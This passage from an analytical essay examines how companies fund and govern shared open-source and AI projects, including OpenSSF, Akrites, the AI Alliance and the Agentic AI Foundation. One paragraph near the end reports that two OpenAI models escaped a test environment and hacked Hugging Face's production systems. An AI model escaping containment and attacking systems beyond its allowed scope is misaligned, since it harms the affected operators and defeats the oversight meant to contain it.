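The move took effect that summer. The foundation kept its mission and had more than 80 member organisations, according to OpenInfra Foundation's *Inside Open Infrastructure* (2025). In *15 Years with OpenStack*, Bryce (2025) presented the move as a natural evolution, but he helped create the foundation and was unlikely to describe the move as a retreat. OpenInfra Foundation's *Resilience for a Changing World* lists the merger among initiatives that supported the foundation's finances, and mentions shared resources and greater efficiency.

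Rival firms still support OpenStack, though fewer of them write its code than at its peak. Rackspace and Amazon continue to donate computing infrastructure, even though OpenStack's backers once wanted to challenge Amazon's dominance. For 2026, Amazon offered $40,000 towards servers that will run OpenSearch for OpenStack's developers.

A large sponsor's departure can also discourage people who never worked for it. When Mozilla withdrew from the programming language Rust, weekly commits immediately fell by 9 per cent and the trend then worsened, according to *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*. The loss of Mozilla's staff explained only part of the fall. Developers who had worked closely with those staff reduced their activity less than more distant contributors, who were still below the earlier trend six months later. The number of first-time contributors also fell sharply.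 A project that loses a sponsor may therefore seem stable because its core developers stay, even as it attracts fewer of the people who would eventually replace them.

### Why surviving foundations are a biased sample

Most research on foundations covers projects that are still active, which makes success look more common than it is. Suppose companies start 100 foundations and 60 close within ten years. If rivals still contribute to 36 of the remaining 40, a researcher who studies only the survivors will find lasting collaboration in 90 per cent of them, compared with 36 per cent of all the foundations started.

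*Why Memory Components Fail* chose its projects from popularity rankings, a practitioners' guide and CNCF's list of current projects. Its author acknowledges that this leaves out projects that died quietly, especially those run by volunteers or foundations, which are more likely to fade away than to announce a new licence. The 5 per cent rate of harmful events at foundation projects is therefore probably too low.

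Foster's study has a similar limit, because it includes only relicensed projects whose forks lasted. Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors had relicensed since 2018 and found lasting forks of only five: the three in the study plus Elastic's Kibana and HashiCorp's Vault. In the other cases, users had to accept the new terms, stay on an old version or move to different software.

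## How OpenSSF and its partners share the cost of security

Companies that share software also share its security flaws, but few earn anything by looking for those flaws. Suppose an audit costs $200,000 and finds a flaw that would otherwise cost each of 1,000 companies $2,000. The audit is worth ten times its price to the group, but no company would pay for it alone, and those that contribute nothing get the corrected code anyway. A bank that stood to lose $300,000 might pay for the whole audit, but only if it already suspected a flaw. Better security in a shared component also rarely wins customers for a firm, because its rivals run the same code.

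### Heartbleed and the first shared fund

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. A browser could check that a connection was still alive by sending the server a short message and asking for it back. OpenSSL didn't check the message's stated length, so an attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent far more, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was in the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and Steve Marquess, who managed its finances, wrote at the time that it received about $2,000 a year in donations.

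Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in all. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit. It also supported the software that synchronizes computers' clocks and OpenSSH, which secures remote logins. It later created a badge for projects that follow good security practices.

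OpenSSL improved a great deal. In a 2020 study, James Walden found that by the end of 2016 the number of commits per month had tripled, the code had become less complex and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The initiative was only partly responsible, since Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL attention and help from elsewhere. Walden's study also shows that counts of known vulnerabilities can be a misleading measure of this kind of work, because OpenSSL had few before Heartbleed mainly because hardly anyone was looking for them.

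### From the Core Infrastructure Initiative to OpenSSF

The initiative mostly gave grants to individual projects, while GitHub and several other companies ran their own overlapping security efforts. In August 2020 the Linux Foundation combined the initiative with GitHub's coalition to form the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF could work on common tools, training and rules for reporting flaws, which also help projects that never receive a grant.

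The next emergency came in December 2021 with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that volunteers maintained at Apache. It let attackers run their own code on a very large number of servers. In May 2022 OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation published a mobilisation plan that covered ten areas of work and would cost about $150 million over two years. Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware together pledged $30 million, a fifth of the total.

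Later spending suggests that funding never approached the planned $75 million a year. OpenSSF (2026) reports that in 2025 its technical council awarded just over $660,000 and Alpha-Omega, a related grant fund, invested $5.8 million. The total, about $6.5 million, is less than a tenth of the planned amount. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall because it leaves out spending on OpenSSF's staff and the wages of members' engineers.

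OpenSSF has the same kind of tiered governing board as other Linux Foundation funds, with "premier" as its top tier. A technical advisory council, partly elected by contributors and partly appointed by the board, oversees the projects and recommends how to spend the money for technical work. OpenSSF's 2025 results don't include a total budget.

OpenSSF had 117 members that year, and 267 people from 112 organisations contributed to its work. In the Linux Foundation as a whole, about ten times as many organisations contribute code as pay dues, so OpenSSF seems to get much less help from non-members. At least eight more members joined in 2026, none at the premier level. Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) lists four companies and the FreeBSD Foundation, and Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* adds three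 companies in November. Several of the companies, such as Aikido and TuxCare, sell products that secure open-source code, so they have an unusually direct commercial reason to take part.

### Scorecard and Sigstore

Scorecard is a program that checks a project's security practices, such as whether a second person reviews each change and whether the project has instructions for reporting a flaw. It marks each practice from 0 to 10 and combines the marks into one score. It needs only public data, so a company can check a component without asking the maintainers. OpenSSF also publishes regular scans of about a million projects.

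Scorecard is widely used, but nobody has yet clearly shown that a high score makes software safer. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), by Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, tested this on JavaScript and Python packages. Scorecard's scores explained only 9 to 12 per cent of the variation in the number of reported vulnerabilities, and packages with higher overall scores had more of them. The most likely explanation is the one in Walden's study, that careful projects attract more people who look for flaws, so the result is only weak evidence against Scorecard.

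Sigstore deals with the narrower problem of verifying that a package came from its stated source. Developers used to sign packages with secret keys that they had to protect for years. With Sigstore, a developer logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. The developer signs the package with a temporary key, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The developer can then throw the key away, so an attacker who later steals the developer's laptop won't find a signing key on it.

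Sigstore has been more widely adopted. Kubernetes has used it to sign releases since 2022, and the main package registries for JavaScript and Python added support in 2023 and 2024. The Python project itself dropped its older signatures in favour of Sigstore from version 3.14. But a signature helps only users who check it, and it doesn't show whether the code is safe. Signing would not have stopped the backdoor discovered in the compression tool xz in 2024, because the attacker had become one of the project's maintainers.

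### Alpha-Omega and the March 2026 grants

Even with tools, someone has to do the repairs. Alpha-Omega, a directed fund that Microsoft and Google started in 2022, pays open-source projects for audits, better release systems and full-time security engineers. In 2025 it gave $5.8 million to 14 projects, an average of about $414,000 each. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists some real improvements that resulted, though it sponsors the fund and chose the examples. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, fixed two high-severity vulnerabilities, the Python package registry improved its detection of malicious packages, and FreeBSD moved to a version of OpenSSL supported until 2030.

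By 2026 the maintainers' main problem was the number of security reports. AI models had become good at finding flaws, and many people were using them on the same code. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. In May Linus Torvalds called the Linux kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers kept using the same tools to report the same flaws. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) describes private reports at record scale on GitHub too.

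In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. AWS gave $2.5 million of the total. The seven donors represent five companies, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind is part of Google. The money is meant to help maintainers sort and fix the security flaws that AI tools find. The sum was large for Alpha-Omega, which had granted just over $20 million in its first four years.

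All the donors build or sell the kind of AI tool that produces the reports. One could see the grants as compensation for extra work that the donors helped impose on volunteers. The donors also have a commercial interest, because their products depend on this code and they want customers to see AI as a defence. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem, and that OpenSSF could provide people to help.

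The programming language PHP is a good example of what money can and can't do. It runs about 70 per cent of websites whose server-side language is known. In 2024 a developer repairing something else noticed signs of a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), every possible fix had drawbacks, the few people who understood the code were busy, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't choose. Work stalled and restarted for months.

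An Alpha-Omega grant then paid for a new security team at the PHP Foundation, which started in May 2026 (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). In August, outside researchers showed that the old flaw could let an attacker run code on a server. The foundation's staff made it their top priority and released patches ten weeks later. The foundation doubts it could have put several people on the problem full time without funding. But the earlier delay was partly a failure of decision-making, which a grant doesn't fix. The security team is now moving to majority decisions.

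OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) concludes that funders should pay for repairs as well as audits, and that companies must then install the repaired versions for the fixes to protect their servers.

### How Akrites handles a report

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites in June to try to organise these repairs across the industry, with 19 founding signatories including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft, OpenAI and the security company Chainguard (Linux Foundation, 2026). Alpha-Omega provided the initial funding. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that members pay fees in one of three tiers and must each supply one to ten engineers.

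Suppose five companies scan the same library in one week and find the same flaw. Without coordination, the maintainer gets five reports with different descriptions and perhaps different patches. Under Akrites, the companies send their findings confidentially to a shared response team, which checks that the flaw is real, recognises that the reports describe the same problem and prepares a single patch. Perron (2026), who directs the team, wrote that it would try to involve maintainers early and would use a larger project's own reporting process where one exists.

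The fix then goes into the original project, on the maintainers' terms, and Akrites discloses the flaw. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will publish the fix itself as a "maintainer of last resort".

That phrase worried some developers. One had heard that Akrites would take over projects that were too slow, and complained on a security mailing list that the foundation's AI-company backers were themselves putting users at risk. Wheeler (2026), a Linux Foundation employee who doesn't work on Akrites, replied that the rule applies only to projects with no active maintainer. The reply settles what the announcement promises, but not who decides whether a maintainer who answers one message a month is active.

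Early results mostly concern incoming reports. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of both OpenSSF and Akrites, told Poireault in August that Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30 per cent of them duplicates, but he did not say how many fixes had been completed. He expected the platform to open for automated reports in September and said the finished software would be open source.

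Results from a parallel OpenAI programme, Patch the Planet, suggest how hard it is to get bugs fixed once they are found. Trail of Bits, a security firm that works on the programme, listed 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Projects had merged fixes for 466 (23 per cent), and another 213 fixes were waiting for a decision. The remaining 1,357 had been reported or confirmed but had no fix in progress upstream. The total includes some reports that turned out not to matter, so the true repair rate is probably higher.

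Akrites also has competition. Poireault counts at least five such initiatives within about two months, including Akrites and Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance. Chainguard had announced its own coalition, Athena, less than two weeks before Akrites was unveiled, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites*. These coalitions are supposed to prevent duplicate reports to maintainers, but they could end up creating more if they scan the same libraries without sharing their findings.

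### Whether confidential work fits the open model

Akrites' fixes are public, but engineers from member companies will know about some flaws before the public does. The founders want critical infrastructure to be protected before attackers can act, so a bank or telephone company that belongs to Akrites might be safer for a few weeks than one that doesn't. This advantage gives firms a reason to pay, much as a closed joint venture does, but it ends when the flaw is disclosed.

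Open-source projects have long kept serious flaws secret until a fix was ready, with advance warning for Linux distributors. Akrites extends that warning to a larger group whose members pay to belong. I think this still fits the open model as long as the delay before disclosure is short and members can't use their early knowledge to sell protection to everyone else.

The letter from Akrites' founders, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, calls confidentiality "non-negotiable" and compares an undisclosed flaw in widely used software to a weapon. Corbet, the editor of LWN, doubts that secrecy is still possible. He argues that if a language model can find a flaw, attackers can find it too, and an embargo may only delay the fix. Someone replied that access to a leading model won't be enough to find flaws once the easy ones are gone.

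The PHP case supports Corbet more than the founders. The security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw on the same day in August. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the identifiers of PHP's two vulnerabilities then leaked on 20 October, before the patches were ready. By then Amazon had already seen someone try to exploit them, four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Either the details had leaked earlier or an attacker had found the vulnerabilities independently.

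Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation accused Chainguard of breaking the embargo. That is one side of a dispute, and PHP's own team wrote the fix, so the case offers little evidence of how well Akrites' response team works. The accusation is still awkward because Chainguard is a founder of Akrites, and the letter warns that each additional party that knows about a flaw makes a leak more likely.

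This suggests that embargoes need to be much shorter than ten weeks, but not that PHP should have published the flaw in August, when it had no safe fix and most of the web was exposed. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks and wants projects to patch and release faster. A shared team of engineers could help them do this even if it can't keep secrets for long.

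### What companies pay and what they gain

Critics say companies give very little compared with what they take. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that it would cost $4.15 billion to write the most widely used open-source code once, and $8.8 trillion if every firm that uses it had to write its own copy. The March grants come to 0.3 per cent of the first figure and about 0.00014 per cent of the second.

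The larger figure is a poor basis for comparison because it is a total rather than a yearly sum, and it measures the cost of doing the same work repeatedly, which no sensible company would do. The grant totals also exclude the wages companies pay for open-source work, which make up most of the estimated $7.7 billion a year that organisations invest in it. But only part of that investment goes to security, and nobody seems to know how much.

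Akrites' engineers could matter more than the grants. If each of the 19 founding signatories supplies between one and ten engineers, and each engineer costs $250,000 a year (a reasonable assumption for security work), the contribution is worth between $4.75 million and $47.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is less than the $75 million a year that OpenSSF's plan called for in 2022, before AI had multiplied the number of known flaws. The founders acknowledge in their letter that companies collectively need to contribute more.

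Companies can commit much more money when customers will pay for the result. In May 2026, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, a project to secure the open-source packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Poireault puts the project's backing at $5 billion, 400 times the March grants.

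## Whether the AI Alliance follows the pattern

In December 2023, more than two years before Lightwell, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a much broader effort to support open AI, with 55 other companies, universities, research institutes and public bodies. Campus Technology's *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance* reported that the members planned to develop safety benchmarks, open models and software for AI chips, and to educate the public about AI and its regulation. They also promised a governing board and a technical oversight committee.

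In Futurum Group's *The Push for Open Systems*, an analyst wondered whether the AI Alliance was an advocacy group, a standards body or a collaboration among companies, and thought it might be all three. Five tests help show how closely it resembles an open-source foundation: whether its outputs carry open licences, whether it holds shared assets, whether technical decisions are separate from funding, whether any company dominates its board, and whether it could survive a founder's departure.

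### From a coalition to two nonprofits

The Alliance had more than 180 member organisations by June 2025, when it incorporated as two nonprofits (AI Alliance, 2025). One, a charity, manages research and open-source projects, and the other, a trade association, works on advocacy, policy and industry standards. In November 2026, a notice on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* still described the charity's application for tax-exempt 501(c)(3) recognition as pending.

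According to the AI Alliance's *Join our community*, organisations could once join only by invitation. In 2026 the trade association began accepting applications for four tiers of paid membership: platinum, gold, silver, and a tier for start-ups and small businesses. The AI Alliance advertises each tier's benefits but not its price. Platinum members get a seat on a committee that steers policy, gold members vote for that committee, and every tier includes working groups, events and publicity. The tiers look much like the Linux Foundation's, except that the seats concern policy rather than a software budget.

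By the summer of 2026 the Alliance had 205 member organisations in 29 countries and more than 30 projects, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*.

### How many founders had released models

The AI Alliance claims to include most of the companies and research labs that have built and released open models. Its founding membership is a good test of that claim. Datanami listed all 57 founding members and credited members with four well-known open models: Llama 2, Stable Diffusion, StarCoder and Bloom. Meta made Llama 2 and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. ServiceNow and Hugging Face led the work on StarCoder, and Hugging Face also organised the project behind Bloom. Four of the 57 founding members, or 7 per cent, therefore account for the models Datanami named.

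Four is a minimum, because Cerebras and Together AI, for example, had also released language models in 2023. But even if the true number were 12, it would be only about a fifth of the 57 founders, 18 of which were universities. DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, which developed R1, Qwen and GPT-OSS, were not among the founders, and neither were Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division or Nvidia.

Many of the AI Alliance's founding companies sold products that complement open models. Hardware makers such as AMD, Intel and Dell have a commercial reason to support open models without releasing any. The Alliance at its launch is therefore poorly described as a body of open-weight developers.

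### Project Tapestry

The Alliance launched its most ambitious project, Tapestry, in April 2026. It is meant to let organisations in different countries train a large AI model together without sharing their data. Its chief science advisor is Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who had left Meta to co-found the start-up AMI Labs.

Each partner trains a copy of the same base model on private data, which changes the model's weights. The partner sends only the new weights to a central system, which merges them with the other partners' weights and sends back an improved model. The simplest way to merge weights is to average them. If one partner's training moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.56 and another's moves it to 0.52, the shared model gets 0.54. Each partner can then adapt the shared model into a version that it alone controls.

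About 30 researchers and partners met in Paris in May to plan the project, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. In June the AI Alliance announced that BharatGen, an Indian group that builds models for the country's languages, would join. On 1 September the project completed two trials across sites in India, Australia and the United States.

The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* reports problems as well as successes. Sites kept training when a partner lost its connection, but halving the number of merges while keeping the total amount of training the same made the result about a third worse. The Indian site, which had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first and merged only a couple of its partner's updates. In another experiment, training a model on culturally specific text changed its answers to surveys about values but did not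 significantly change its behavior in open-ended use.

The partners' uneven hardware is a problem for the coalition as well as for the engineers, because the partner with the most computing power has less reason to stay if it learns little from the others.

Tapestry also faces the free-riding problem. The Alliance offers contributors access to improved base models and the right to build their own versions, but it describes the base model as open. Under an open licence, outsiders would get both benefits without contributing. Contributors would need some other private return, such as a say in governance or a model that works better in their own language. That might be enough for a government whose language existing models handle badly.

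The Alliance planned to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. It won't attempt a frontier-scale model before the summer of 2027, and then only if it has enough data, computing power and money. Until it can train a large model of its own, the project expects to build on an existing open-weight model, according to its technical website.

The consortium so far consists of BharatGen, Monash University, Stony Brook University and two start-ups, Flower Labs and Aitomatic. OpenMined, Common Crawl and the mobile operators' association GSMA are joining for the next stage. Few of these organisations compete with one another, and neither IBM nor Meta is among them. So even if Tapestry succeeds, it will be stronger evidence that research groups can train models together than that rival companies will do so.

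### Open licences, but few shared assets

The Alliance follows the pattern well on licensing. The contributor instructions in its *AIA NAIRR Pilot* put code under the Apache License and documents and data under similarly permissive terms. Member-owned projects must also commit to permissive licensing. The results are therefore public.

Ownership is more complicated because the Alliance has two kinds of project. It owns and governs its "Core" projects. A member company or institution owns and governs each "Supported" project, and the Alliance provides help such as publicity and introductions to customers. The Alliance's *Open Agent Hub*, a catalogue of work on AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks), lists 15 projects, nine of them Core.

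That count overstates the Alliance's shared property, because some of the Core projects are written guides rather than software. Members control several of the larger tools. IBM is the principal developer of Context Forge, which connects agents to outside tools, and IBM Research is that of Unitxt, which evaluates models. AI Alliance's *Open Models and Data Projects* also lists IBM Research as principal developer of Docling, which converts documents into usable data, and TerraTorch, which handles satellite images.

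The AI Alliance presents this as an advantage, promising project leaders support "without inflexible requirements for IP transfer and rule by committee". A company can join more easily if it doesn't have to give anything away. But a Supported project offers outsiders little protection from hold-up. Its owner can change the project's direction or put later versions under a restrictive licence, and the Alliance has no trademark it could use to prevent this.

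The Linux Foundation asks for a project's trademark (LF AI & Data, *Host Your Project*). IBM has accepted such terms for work it shares with direct rivals. In 2025 IBM, Red Hat, Google Cloud, CoreWeave and Nvidia founded llm-d, which helps companies run large language models efficiently across many machines. IBM's *Artificial intelligence news* reported in October 2026 that the Linux Foundation's CNCF now governs it. Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance also moved to the Linux Foundation (Campus Technology, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, 2026).

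When the AI Alliance launched, Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation, itself a founding member, spoke of "a neutral home for essential elements of the AI ecosystem", according to TechRepublic's *Global AI Alliance Aims to Accelerate Responsible and Transparent AI Innovation*. IBM and its rivals chose the Linux Foundation as that home for at least one project, llm-d.

### Who makes the technical decisions

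Platinum members of the AI Alliance pay for influence over policy, while project leaders remain in charge of engineering. In principle, the Alliance separates money from technical decisions more clearly than the Confidential Computing Consortium does, since the Consortium's top membership tier comes with a seat on its technical council.

In practice the separation is weaker. Platinum and gold members can lead working groups and get support for their own projects. In a Supported project, the company that pays the developers usually also decides what they build. That isn't unusual in open source. Meta's engineers still merged every change to PyTorch after the project moved to a foundation, but the project at least gained a board on which other companies could object.

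One person can also hold several roles in a Core project. Christopher Nguyen is Tapestry's chief architect, his company Aitomatic belongs to the consortium, and he sits on the charity's board. Such overlaps are common in young projects that depend on a few enthusiasts. According to CDO Magazine, the Alliance has said that a global board will govern Tapestry, but the project's roadmap still listed initial governance as current work in autumn 2026.

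Member organisations have a collective say through the Alliance's steering committee, which has members from 20 organisations and advises on the strategy and progress of projects.

### Who sits on the boards

When the Alliance incorporated, IBM's Anthony Annunziata and a representative of Meta were to co-chair both boards. Later versions of the AI Alliance's *Leadership* show that this arrangement changed considerably over the next year and a half.

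| Date | Charity's board | Trade association's board |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | IBM and Meta as co-chairs; BrightQuery, Common Crawl, ETH Zurich, MLCommons | IBM and Meta as co-chairs; Aitomatic, ServiceNow |
| April 2026 | IBM, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons; no names yet for Meta or ETH Zurich | IBM, Aitomatic, ServiceNow; no name yet for Meta |
| June 2026 | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | IBM, Aitomatic, BrightQuery |
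| August 2026 | IBM (chair), Aitomatic, AMI Labs, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | IBM |
| November 2026 | Aitomatic, AMI Labs, BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons | No names |

In August the AI Alliance listed only Annunziata on the trade association's board, and he also chaired the charity. If that list was complete, the association, which lobbied for the whole open-source AI industry, had an IBM employee as its sole director and so failed the test of having a board that no company dominates.

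By late November the AI Alliance no longer listed Annunziata on either board. The charity's remaining directors came from five organisations, none of them a large technology company, so its board now passes the test. The test can't be applied to the association's board because no directors were listed. The association may be between boards, since paying members have only recently begun to join, but a company considering platinum membership would want to know who decides how to spend its dues.

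The charity's board avoids dominance partly because the largest companies aren't on it. On a typical Linux Foundation board, by contrast, direct competitors sit together and each can see what the others are asking for.

### Whether the Alliance could lose a founder

Meta has already stepped back. More than nine months after the announcement that it would co-chair both boards, it had still not named anyone to those roles, and by June 2026 the AI Alliance no longer listed Meta's seats. The trade association still counts Meta as a member.

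Meta's business had also changed. In April 2026 it released a closed model, Muse Spark, the first from its new research group. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier open-source strategy, although Quartz (2026) reported that Meta hoped to open later versions. The change in strategy may explain why Meta left the boards, but the vacant seats and the closed release don't prove that it does.

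The Alliance has carried on without Meta's leadership. It launched Tapestry, opened its paid tiers and was still publishing news in November. This is evidence that it can survive a founder's retreat, but Meta's retreat was probably easy to survive, because Meta had never filled its seats and doesn't appear as principal developer of any project in the Alliance's main catalogues. The most visible remaining link to Meta is Llama Stack, a set of tools for building applications around Meta's models.

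IBM would be much harder to replace. It develops several of the best-known Supported projects and employs the Alliance's European lead. It was also still active after October. An Alliance event took place at its New York office that month, and in November IBM published a design for Indian AI infrastructure with BharatGen and the company NxtGen. If IBM left, anyone could keep using the code, as happened when companies left the Symbian Foundation. But other members would have to take over the maintenance, and there is no evidence yet that they would.

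### What outsiders use

Few people outside the Alliance seem to have taken up its Core projects. In early March 2026, several of them had few GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark a project, and few forks, which are copies users make to prepare their own changes.

| Core project | Purpose | Stars | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllyCat | A chatbot that answers questions about a website | 78 | 39 |
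| Gofannon | A tool for quickly building trial versions of agents | 62 | 18 |
| Deep Research Agent | An example agent that gathers and summarises information | 49 | 7 |
| Semiont | A knowledge base that people and agents edit together | 29 | 1 |
| Testing AI Agent Applications | Guidance and tools for testing | 6 | 3 |

AllyCat's 39 copies suggest that some outsiders have at least experimented with it. Semiont had 42 proposed changes waiting for review but only one copy, so most of the activity probably came from a small team. These figures exclude anyone who reads a guide or downloads code without using a GitHub account. They also predate CUBE, a common format for AI benchmarks that the Alliance announced in April.

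Some domain-specific models are better examples of shared development. The AI Alliance lists itself, Aitomatic, the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron and the software company FPT as principal developers of SemiKong, a language model for the semiconductor industry. Tapestry also has contributors from several institutions.

BigCode, the group that developed StarCoder, has 1,200 members in 60 countries, and ServiceNow, which co-founded it, uses the models in its product Now Assist. However, BigCode released StarCoder before the Alliance existed. The Alliance can publicise such projects and help them find partners, but their success is little evidence of whether the Alliance's own structure attracts developers.

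### What the Agentic AI Foundation was given

In December 2025, two years after the Alliance's launch, Anthropic, OpenAI and Block gave three widely used projects to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a directed fund inside the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP). By then, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, programs that make a tool or data source available to AI applications. OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, a convention for a plain text file that tells coding agents how to work on a software project. More than 60,000 projects and agent frameworks had adopted it in four months, and rival products such as GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI could read it. Block contributed goose, an agent that runs on the user's own computer and uses MCP to reach other software.

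Common protocols save work for competitors and their customers. Suppose five AI assistants each need to connect to 100 business tools. If every pair needs its own connector, developers must write 500. With a common protocol, each assistant and each tool needs only one, or 105 in all. A company that starts a sixth assistant writes one more connector instead of 100. The assistants can still compete on the quality of their models, which probably matters much more to customers than how the connectors work.

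The companies gave similar reasons when they joined. Google's Richard Seroter said that new technology needs shared standards to become widely adopted. Cloudflare's Dane Knecht wanted developers to build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in", and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services said that a neutral home would let them invest with confidence. This is the hold-up argument applied to companies that build MCP servers.

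Each of the foundation's eight platinum members has a seat on its governing board: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By February 2026 the board had a chair, David Nalley of Amazon. No company has a majority, and several of the eight compete directly in AI, so this board meets the test more convincingly than either of the Alliance's boards. The three founders' veto over structural changes weakens that conclusion, but the veto lasts only for the start-up period.

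Membership also grew quickly. The foundation began with 49 members and added 97 by late February, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *News*. It announced another 43 that spring. If none left, it had 189 members within months, almost as many as the Alliance had after two and a half years. Most of the foundation's members pay dues, whereas the Alliance has only recently introduced them. IBM, Oracle and Hugging Face, all founding members of the Alliance, were among the first to join the foundation, but Meta wasn't on the launch list.

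The Agentic AI Foundation also does better than the Alliance on shared assets, since the Linux Foundation holds MCP's trademarks, although MCP's maintainers stayed the same. It hasn't yet had to survive the loss of a founder, and it deserves little credit for the popularity of MCP and AGENTS.md, which rivals had adopted before the donation. The most important difference between the two bodies may be the order of events. The foundation started with technology that competitors already depended on, so they had a reason to pay for its upkeep, while the Alliance recruited a broad membership first and then looked for projects its members would share.

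### Advocacy and engineering

The Alliance's membership dues directly fund mostly advocacy. The trade association lists four programmes for its dues in 2026 and 2027: a public awareness campaign, publications about open-source AI, education for Congress and government agencies, and a proposed policy framework. Tapestry's partners join through a separate application process rather than a membership tier.

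The Alliance has bigger plans for engineering but still has to pay for them. The charity and the association together aim to raise more than $100 million for open data, models and agents, plus donated computing equivalent to 10,000 AI chips running for a year. The dues clearly favour advocacy, but without figures for what the Alliance has raised or spent, it's impossible to say whether advocacy or engineering gets more money overall.

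The AI Alliance's best-known campaign was against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most expensive AI models. In September 2024, while the governor was deciding whether to sign it, the Alliance argued that the bill would burden open-source development and make start-ups rely more on proprietary systems. The governor vetoed it later that month, though many other groups and companies had also opposed it.

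The Alliance justifies doing both kinds of work by arguing that open AI needs favourable laws as well as good software. In an August 2026 summary of a members' briefing, it compared the present to 1994, when it was unclear whether open protocols or closed networks would dominate the internet. The trade association warns that regulation could block open models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". If governments made it too risky to publish a model's weights, Tapestry could train an excellent model and still be unable to release it. People who build such models can also tell legislators which rules are workable.

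Having two organisations makes legal sense too. US law limits lobbying by charities but not by trade associations. According to the August summary, the association can also raise money for open-source projects, so companies that join mainly for the lobbying might end up supporting research.

This is a reasonable case for having both bodies, but competing firms can share code more easily than advocacy. A company can use a testing tool without agreeing with its engineers, but a policy campaign is made on behalf of every member. Some developers might value the Alliance's work on AI safety and still favour a law like SB 1047. They can contribute to the Alliance's Core projects as outsiders, without paying dues to the trade association.

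## Which open-weight developers have joined safety and security bodies

A company that joins a body for AI safety or security may pay dues, contribute tools or data, share information about incidents, or accept limits on which models it releases. Journalists often call all of these "joining", but they burden a company in very different ways. Contributing a tool takes engineers' time, though the company may already have built it for its own use. Sharing an incident report can embarrass the company and help someone sue it, and accepting a limit on releases can mean giving up a product.

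Any developer can join the technical work of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) for free, while sponsors supply the money. An engineer whose employer pays nothing may well do more for the coalition than a sponsor does.

Limits on release matter most for open-weight models because a company can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can add a filter later or switch the model off.

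### Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but the tools' safety filters blocked some of the work. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*.

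On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source security tools for AI. Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, counted nearly 40 technology companies at the launch. The new group is separate from the AI Alliance that IBM and Meta started, although IBM belongs to both. The new group's plans for finding and fixing vulnerabilities build on Akrites, the Linux Foundation's shared repair team.

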